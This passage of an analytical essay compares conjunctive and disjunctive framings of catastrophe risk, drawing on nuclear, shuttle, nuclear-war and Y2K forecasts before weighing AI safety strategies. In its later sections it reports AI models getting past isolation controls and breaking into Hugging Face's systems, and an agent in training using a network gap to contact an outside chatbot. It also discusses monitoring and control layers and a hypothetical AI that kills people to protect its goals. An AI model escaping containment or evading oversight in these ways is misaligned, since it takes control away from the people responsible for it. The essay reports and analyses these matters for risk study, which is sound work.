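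*'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a much lower headline figure of 1.6 percent. Its author picked one person's answer at random for each of six stages, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. The 1.6 percent is the geometric mean, an average that gives very low results much more influence than the ordinary average does.

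The geometric mean depends on whether we average the chances of catastrophe or the chances of survival. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then about 20 percent, but the geometric mean is 2 percent. The geometric mean of the chances of survival is 77 percent, so the two figures add up to only 79 percent. The ordinary average is the right one for someone who wants to know how likely catastrophe is. Taking the estimates for different stages from different people also loses the correlations between one person's answers, such as a tendency to worry about both alignment and a takeover.

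The survey probably understates the effect of framing. Respondents gave both kinds of answer in the same questionnaire, so they could make the two consistent, and many had probably thought about the risk before. Framing might have a much larger effect on someone with no settled view.

The survey also included no questions about hurdles. In a better test, researchers would randomly divide people into three groups and ask one for the overall risk, one about stages on the way to catastrophe, and one about hurdles on the way to survival. Everyone would then answer the other two sets of questions, so that researchers could compare both the groups and each person's own answers. Researchers would also need to ask whether humanity could survive without clearing every hurdle, and whether catastrophe could happen without every stage. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether two answers differed because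 of the framing or because the lists described different risks.

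## How did such reasoning do on past catastrophe forecasts?

A survey like that could show how framing changes an estimate, but not which estimate is closest to the truth. To judge that, we need forecasts we can compare with what happened. Silver's forecast about Trump is one, but it concerned an election rather than a catastrophe. People have also estimated the risk of reactor accidents, space shuttle losses, nuclear war and mass computer failure, often by listing the stages leading to disaster or the different routes to it.

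### The Reactor Safety Study

Early estimates of the risk of a severe nuclear accident were often around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission based such a figure on a poll of experts in 1957, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how General Electric got the same figure in 1966 by assuming that a catastrophe needed three systems to fail, giving each a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and multiplying those chances together.

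The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was much more thorough. Sixty people worked on it over three years. They used fault trees and traced thousands of possible accidents forward from an initial failure. They added up the paths and estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five in either direction.

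The Commission then asked a group of outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It could be too high because the study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, or too low because the study handled failures with a shared cause poorly and might have missed some accidents. The reviewers were sure only that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

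In March 1975, one shared cause, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. At the worst point, the only water reaching the reactor came from a pump that was meant for another purpose and was too small to keep the reactor cool for long. The staff improvised and saved the reactor. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the *Reactor Safety Study* would not have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents.

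The study later put the chance that the fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300. It treated the failure of the last four pressure valves as a random event that could have happened at any time, but the valves failed because their shared air supply ran out. The reviewers compared this to seeing a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15 percent chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

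### Three accidents

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years by then. If the total was 500, the 1975 figure implied a 2.5 percent chance of a core melt over that period.

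The study had considered this type of accident. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the study found small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, but that the Commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. The forecast may have been too low, but the study also contained a useful warning that the regulator had been slow to act on.

The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. In a magazine article published about two months before the April 1986 accident, Ukraine's power minister had put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. For a single test, the operators had switched off several protections at the same time, and when they tried to shut the reactor down, its control rods at first increased the power.

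The forecast for Fukushima did much worse. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the National Academies' study of the accident, reports that the plant's owner had predicted core damage about once in a million reactor-years at full power. The owner's calculation covered only failures that began inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and tsunamis. It also considered each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without electricity could get some from its neighbour. In March 2011 a tsunami hit all the reactors at once, and three melted down.

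The plant had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12. Raju calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion. But if a tsunami of that size reached the site once in 1,000 years, that one route to an accident would be 1,000 times as likely as all the routes in the owner's calculation combined.

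### Predicted and observed rates

| Source of the figure | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 (core melt) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Fukushima's owner, before the accident | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Models of individual US plants, mostly since 2008 | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| US record: one accident | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record to 2012: eight reactors | 1 in 1,900 |

The US and world rates are weaker evidence against the 1975 study than they seem. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, calculate that one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. Even at a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident over that many reactor-years was 17 percent.

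The world total includes accidents at reactors very different from those in the study, and some of the accidents were much smaller. In one of the eight accidents, at Saint-Laurent in France, 50 kilograms of fuel melted, while a large American reactor holds about 100 tons. Siu and colleagues also object that a worldwide rate treats plants with different designs, sites and regulators as identical and ignores decades of improvements. The 1975 figure was probably too low, but the record doesn't show that it was far too low.

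Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. If so, the chance of even one core melt in the US record so far was only about 2 or 3 percent.

Companies have claimed much lower rates for newer designs, from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million. Raju argues that the world's accidents rule out such figures, even if safety has improved exponentially. The claims for a new design can't be tested directly against the record of old reactors, but Fukushima's owner had been nearly as confident about an old design.

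It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from shared causes and missing routes, though at Fukushima they explain nearly all of it. The 1975 study gave no figures for earthquakes, fires or floods. American studies from the mid-1990s that included them averaged about 1 in 10,000, twice the 1975 figure, but changes to the plants and the models also affected that number, so the doubling is only a rough guide to the effect of leaving those hazards out. Some of the 1978 reviewers thought that missing accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Another reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex machine.

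The studies also changed the risks they estimated, because engineers acted on the findings. A valve problem turned out to be the main contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. Engineers had dealt with it by 1978, which made the old estimate for those reactors too high.

### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He pointed out that, by management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

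NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was 39 percent if the engineers were right and about 1 in a million if the managers were.

The managers had not got their figure by carefully multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative judgments of risk and recommended more use of probabilities. Feynman thought the managers were treating past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not supposed to erode at all. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three.

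The joint that failed on *Challenger* had two seals, one as a backup for the other, and cold weather had stiffened both. A fault tree that treated the seals as independent would have missed this shared cause, but people can be just as overconfident when they estimate the overall risk as a single number, without listing stages.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, combined the shuttle's current risk model with what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk at earlier dates. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, the study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s fatal flight.

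By these figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in its first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing one or none was about 25 percent. The early flights may therefore have been lucky, or the later estimate may be somewhat too high. An analyst who knows what went wrong can include dangers that the original engineers didn't know about, but may also give them too much weight.

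### The nuclear war that has not happened

In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. His argument was disjunctive. If enough countries had enough bombs, some would explode, whether through accident, folly or madness.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Snow's forecast assumed that there would be no agreement on nuclear tests, that the arms race would speed up and that more countries would join it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, and fewer countries built bombs than he expected. His warning may have helped a little. Still, the arms race continued, and both superpowers had many more weapons in 1970 than in 1960, so he was at least wrong to be certain.

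Other forecasts were less extreme. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29 percent on average. No attack came, but if that estimate was accurate, there was still about a 70 percent chance that none would.

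In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the annual risk of a full nuclear war that begins with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied the yearly rate of dangerous events by the chances that such an event becomes a major crisis, that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and that this leads to full-scale war. His result was between 0.02 and 0.5 percent per year. Even the higher figure gives a 68 percent chance of no such war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against his estimate.

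Those 77 years are more informative about high estimates. At a constant risk of 1 percent per year, the chance of getting through them without a nuclear war is 46 percent, but at 5 percent per year it is 2 percent. As a clear case of the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, suppose someone had listed ten independent routes to nuclear war and cautiously given each a 1 percent chance per year. The chance of avoiding all ten for 77 years would be about 1 in 2,300.

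Several near misses suggest that the risk of nuclear war was not tiny. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But it isn't obvious how close these incidents came to war. Discussing the Browns Ferry nuclear plant fire, Lewis and colleagues wrote that a meteorite landing within a hundred yards is a near miss because it lands at random, while a car passing within five feet usually isn't one because its driver is steering.

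The false alarms were partly like the meteorite and partly like the car. Petrov was on duty in 1983 by luck. But if he had believed the alarm, his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to launch. Each route to war was a chain of stages, and we can't tell from the number of alarms how likely the later stages were.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. People feared failures in power grids, banks, telephone networks, air traffic control and other systems. Any one of these failures could have done serious damage, and they could all have happened on the same day because the systems shared the same fault. In 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni estimated a 70 percent chance that the fault would cause a severe worldwide recession.

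The failures that occurred were mostly small. In one of the more serious, a laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. There was no worldwide recession in 2000.

A forecast that the Y2K bug would cause serious disruption if nobody made repairs could have been correct. The United States alone spent roughly $100 billion on preparations, and programmers found and repaired many programs that would have failed. The problem was also easier to solve because the programs shared the same fault, so everyone knew the cause and the deadline and could copy one another's repairs.

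But Yardeni already knew in 1998 that people were making repairs, and his 70 percent was supposed to allow for the ones they would finish in time. So he must have underestimated the repairs, overestimated the damage from the faults that remained, or been unlucky.

Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing late or spent relatively little, yet they didn't have many more problems than the United States. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary and that the worst forecasts overestimated how failures would spread. The comparison is rough, because these countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that others had already repaired.

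### What survivors can't observe

Forecasts of human extinction have an extra problem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. People can count reactor accidents and revise their estimates of the risk. But anyone who looks back at humanity's record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low.

If 100 planets each had a 1 percent risk of extinction per year and another 100 had a 0.1 percent risk, about 46 of the first group and 93 of the second would still have people on them after 77 years. Historians on all 139 would find no extinction in their planet's past, so those on the 46 dangerous planets might conclude that their ancestors had worried too much.

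Philosophers disagree about what the historians should infer from their planet's survival. Some say it is still evidence of safety, because two-thirds of the surviving planets are safer ones. Others say it is no evidence either way, because the historians could not have observed anything else. On either view, a long list of failed extinction forecasts would not show that such forecasts are always wrong.

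This matters less for the other cases. Reactor accidents and shuttle losses leave plenty of people to count them, and so would a severe recession. Even a large nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the absence of one since 1949 keeps most of its value as evidence. People have also lived through near misses, although fewer would be alive to report them if near misses often led to extinction.

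### Is there a general tilt?

The worst underestimates came from organisations describing the safety of their own machines, and the overestimates came from people warning about a danger. This fits both fallacy charges, since Fukushima's owner left out routes to an accident and shared causes, while Snow and Yardeni gave too much weight to the number of ways things could go wrong. But both groups also had other reasons to sound reassuring or alarming, so the framing may not have caused the errors.

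The cases are also a biased sample. People still discuss NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 because *Challenger* broke up. If a dam's engineers estimated a tiny risk in 1960 and the dam is still standing, hardly anyone has reason to look up their figure. Many failed predictions of disaster have been forgotten too.

A very low estimate is also much easier to discredit than a moderate one. A single accident is strong evidence against a forecast of 1 in a million, while ten years without one are only weak evidence against a forecast of 29 percent. A collection of famous mistakes will therefore tend to contain more underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

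The record of past forecasts shows no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate catastrophe, and it gives no factor for correcting an estimate about AI. But it is a reason to distrust extreme figures. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that it has missed something important and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

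The same applies to forecasts of near-certain doom, as Englander's doubts about the rocket comparison showed. In both cases the forecaster has to judge how likely the analysis is to be wrong, and AI has had no accidents of the relevant kind to base that judgment on.

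## What does the framing change about what to do?

Ruth and Omar have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check their estimates. Suppose there are three possible failures, each with an independent 50 percent chance, and they have enough money to rule out one. Ruth thinks catastrophe requires all three, while Omar thinks any one is enough.

| Failures ruled out | Risk if catastrophe needs all three | Risk if any one is enough |
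|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| One | 0% | 75% |
| Two | 0% | 50% |
| Three | 0% | 0% |

The first fix lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points for both Ruth and Omar. In Ruth's framing, securing any one link removes the whole risk, so further fixes add nothing. In Omar's, closing one route only raises the chance of survival from 12.5 to 25 percent. Closing the second adds 25 points and closing the third adds 50, so it would be a mistake for him to stop after the first.

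Most real measures make a failure less likely without ruling it out. If a measure halves the probability of one failure, Ruth's risk also halves, to about 6 percent, and Omar's chance of survival rises by 6 points, to 19 percent. Halving all three probabilities would raise Omar's chance by 30 points, to 42 percent, much more than three times the gain from halving one.

Omar therefore has good reason to look for measures that act on every route at once. Suppose a worldwide halt to building dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance of working and changes nothing if it fails. Attempting the halt would raise his chance of survival to 39 percent, so he should prefer it to closing one route for certain. The same attempt would lower Ruth's risk only from 12.5 percent to about 9 percent, so she should secure a link instead.

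### Stop building, or add safeguards?

MIRI's call for a halt to building superintelligence fits Omar's reasoning. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, objected that alignment research is hugely important, but readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would conclude "just try to ban it, everything else is futile". Harms replied that he does alignment research at MIRI, and that MIRI's greatest hope is for a ban to slow AI progress until alignment research catches up.

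On that view, the ban and the research each make the other more valuable. Suppose researchers have a 5 percent chance of solving alignment without a halt and a 60 percent chance with one. A 30 percent chance of a halt then raises the overall chance of a solution from 5 to 21.5 percent. Without the research, a temporary halt would only postpone the problem.

Alignment research looks more valuable on Adelstein's list, because he thinks catastrophe requires five failures. If the chance that better alignment methods work rose from 70 to 85 percent, the chance that they fail would halve, and so would his 2.6 percent estimate of the risk. The research can still help in Omar's model, where closing one route to catastrophe doubles the chance of survival.

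AI companies mostly add layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, if one layer fails, the others are meant to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can step in. This is Ruth's structure. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it can't yet be sure that a model is aligned, and more on alignment once staff use the model for real work.

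Two incidents tested these layers. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Then on September 20, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours.

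In September, a second layer worked after the first had failed, but more slowly than we would want with a more dangerous model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give it, which may have been most of the delay.

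OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Until someone can make such a case, nobody knows to what extent the four layers could fail for the same reasons.

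Adding layers of safeguards at one company also doesn't reduce the risk from the others. Suppose six companies each have an independent 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, which gives humanity a 26 percent chance of survival. If one company adds enough layers to cut its own risk to 1 percent, that chance rises only to 32 percent. If all six do so, it rises to 94 percent. A company causes a catastrophe only if all its safeguards fail, but humanity survives only if every company avoids causing one, so even a company that trusts its own safeguards has a reason to want rules for everyone.

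OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the leading companies and intervention by governments. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, as MIRI does alignment research and OpenAI has stopped training twice. They still disagree about when it is safe to continue building. OpenAI resumed after 11 days with better safeguards, while Yudkowsky and Soares think no safeguards based on current understanding would be enough for superintelligence.

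### Three barriers to extinction

Ruth's advice to secure one link works only if someone can secure a link completely. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, consider what to do when every barrier is imperfect. In their model, a danger has to get past prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, then response, which keeps it from becoming global, and finally resilience, which lets some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from that danger is

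p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Each assumes that the danger has passed the earlier barriers.

Suppose c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 10 percent, so the risk of extinction is 1 percent. Lowering g by 5 points reduces the risk to 0.9 percent, but lowering e by 5 points halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability a given budget can halve the most times. A probability close to 100 percent may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

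Halving a probability usually gets harder once the cheapest improvements have been made, so a large budget should normally be split among all three barriers. A small budget may be best spent entirely on one. This advice is less extreme than Ruth's, although it assumes the same conjunctive structure.

One of their examples is an AI that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Prevention is difficult because nobody has seen the danger before, and response is difficult because a single improvement to the AI could greatly increase the damage. Unlike an asteroid, the AI could also look for survivors and anticipate their plans. If that makes e nearly 100 percent, shelters would do little against such an AI, though they could still help in a pandemic.

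The model also gives Ruth a reason to favour broad measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a regional war could damage international cooperation and so weaken many defences, even if the war never threatened humanity. In the example above, where the risk is 1 percent, raising all three probabilities by half would increase it to 3.4 percent, and lowering each by a fifth would nearly halve it.

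Their calculation covers only extinction, one danger at a time, and leaves out how one barrier can affect another. A shelter could keep people alive under a hostile AI without restoring humanity's control of the future. Someone who also wants to avoid smaller catastrophes should put more weight on prevention, because lowering e makes no difference to a disaster that never becomes global.

### A different strategy for each way of surviving

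Cappelen and colleagues use the same kind of structure but recommend a different strategy for each of their four ways to survive. If scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, safety work should focus on lesser harms such as misinformation. If survival depends on oversight, people need better tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems. If it depends on AI systems having goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, alignment research is worth funding, but people should also treat AI systems well and perhaps give them rights, because systems that people try to dominate may fight back.

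The last two strategies can conflict. An AI that might have accepted a partnership could see constant surveillance and an off switch as attempts to dominate it. Strengthening one protection would then weaken the other, so anyone adding safeguards would have to compare the two effects.

The fourth way to survive is a ban on research into more powerful AI, and here their advice is more controversial. They think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban, so preventing them may make a ban less likely. In their example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

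Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to make sure that an accident or near accident leads to a ban. They say campaigners should blame the whole industry instead of a few bad companies. They also see a reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause over laws that require a licence before release, because licences would prevent more accidents and so leave fewer chances to win a ban.

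They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. Preventing it avoids the direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They also give reasons to doubt that accidents lead to bans. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but no government has banned cars. After an accident, people tend to blame human error or assume that they can fix the fault and carry on. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but no such reaction has lasted for the thousands of years their model requires.

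The events of 2026 mostly support these doubts. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delayed release in September and calls from industry leaders for a slowdown. These changes are real but temporary or voluntary, and a much larger accident might have a different effect.

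They also suggest a better option than allowing accidents. OpenAI paused its training even though no city had been lost. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a near accident might be enough for a ban, so the safety technology in their example could stop the attack and its developers could then publish the evidence. The mistake in their example is arguably that nobody acts on the near miss, and people could still act on it if safety technology were better.

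Accident prevention can also strengthen the other protections. Their moderate optimist gives every protection a 50 percent chance and so puts the risk at 6.25 percent. Suppose work on preventing accidents raises the chance that oversight succeeds to 60 percent but lowers the chance of a ban to 45 percent. The total risk still falls, to 5.5 percent. The work would be harmful overall only if it lowered the chance of a ban below 37.5 percent, which is possible but would be a large effect for safety work to have on world politics.

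### Preparing society for many dangers

Advice to prepare society for AI often combines the two structures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, recommend a broad portfolio of defences of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. They accept that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

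They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, danger can come from many places, and making one company's models safe doesn't remove the danger from the others. But they think human institutions limit how quickly AI can change the world, which gives society a chance to stop an AI-assisted attack from becoming a catastrophe. Their advice makes the most sense if many things could each trigger a disaster, but any disaster would also have to get past society's defences.

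For example, suppose 20 groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of using AI to release a dangerous virus. The chance of at least one release is 64 percent. Completely stopping one group lowers this only to 62 percent. But if better ventilation, testing and vaccines gave each release an independent 90 percent chance of being contained, the chance that at least one gets out of control would fall to under 10 percent. These defences work even when nobody knows which group to watch.

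This is a strong argument for resilience against misuse, where the attackers are people with limited skill and resources, but it is much weaker against a superintelligence that could study society's defences and defeat all of them. Kapoor and colleagues object to treating superintelligence as so powerful that institutions no longer matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be that powerful, so they would expect resilience to fail when it was most needed.

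Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". This weakens the claim that hardly anyone is paying for the work, though one funder's commitment doesn't show that societies are well prepared. If the money goes to the cheapest improvements first, further spending on resilience will do less good, and other defences may become better value.

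### When the framing should not matter

Someone who has a complete model of the risk should choose the same action however they write the model down.

The forecaster whose three stages had chances of 80, 50 and 50 percent put the risk at 20 percent. She could fund alignment research that lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 to 40 percent, which would reduce the risk to 16 percent. Or she could fund monitoring that lowers the chance that nobody stops the AI from 50 to 30 percent, which would reduce it to 12 percent. If she lists ways to survive instead, the research raises the chance of survival from 80 to 84 percent and the monitoring raises it to 88. If the two cost the same, monitoring is better under either framing.

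She could still mislead a donor by saying that the monitoring cuts the risk by 40 percent, which sounds more impressive than saying that it raises the chance of survival by 10 percent. Both descriptions refer to the same 8 futures out of 100. The safest way to compare measures that address different dangers is to count the futures each one saves.

The framing may also affect which measures people think of. Someone reading a list of stages will tend to look for the easiest one to block. If the risk is presented as a list of routes instead, they are more likely to notice what the routes have in common. Writing the model both ways is an easy way to find more options before choosing.

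Someone who is unsure whether Ruth or Omar has the right model can still decide what to do. Suppose the choice is again between ruling out one failure for certain and a 30 percent chance of a worldwide halt. If Ruth and Omar are equally likely to be right, ruling out one failure lowers the overall risk from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, and trying for the halt lowers it to 35 percent. Trying for the halt is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance that Omar is right above about 39 percent.
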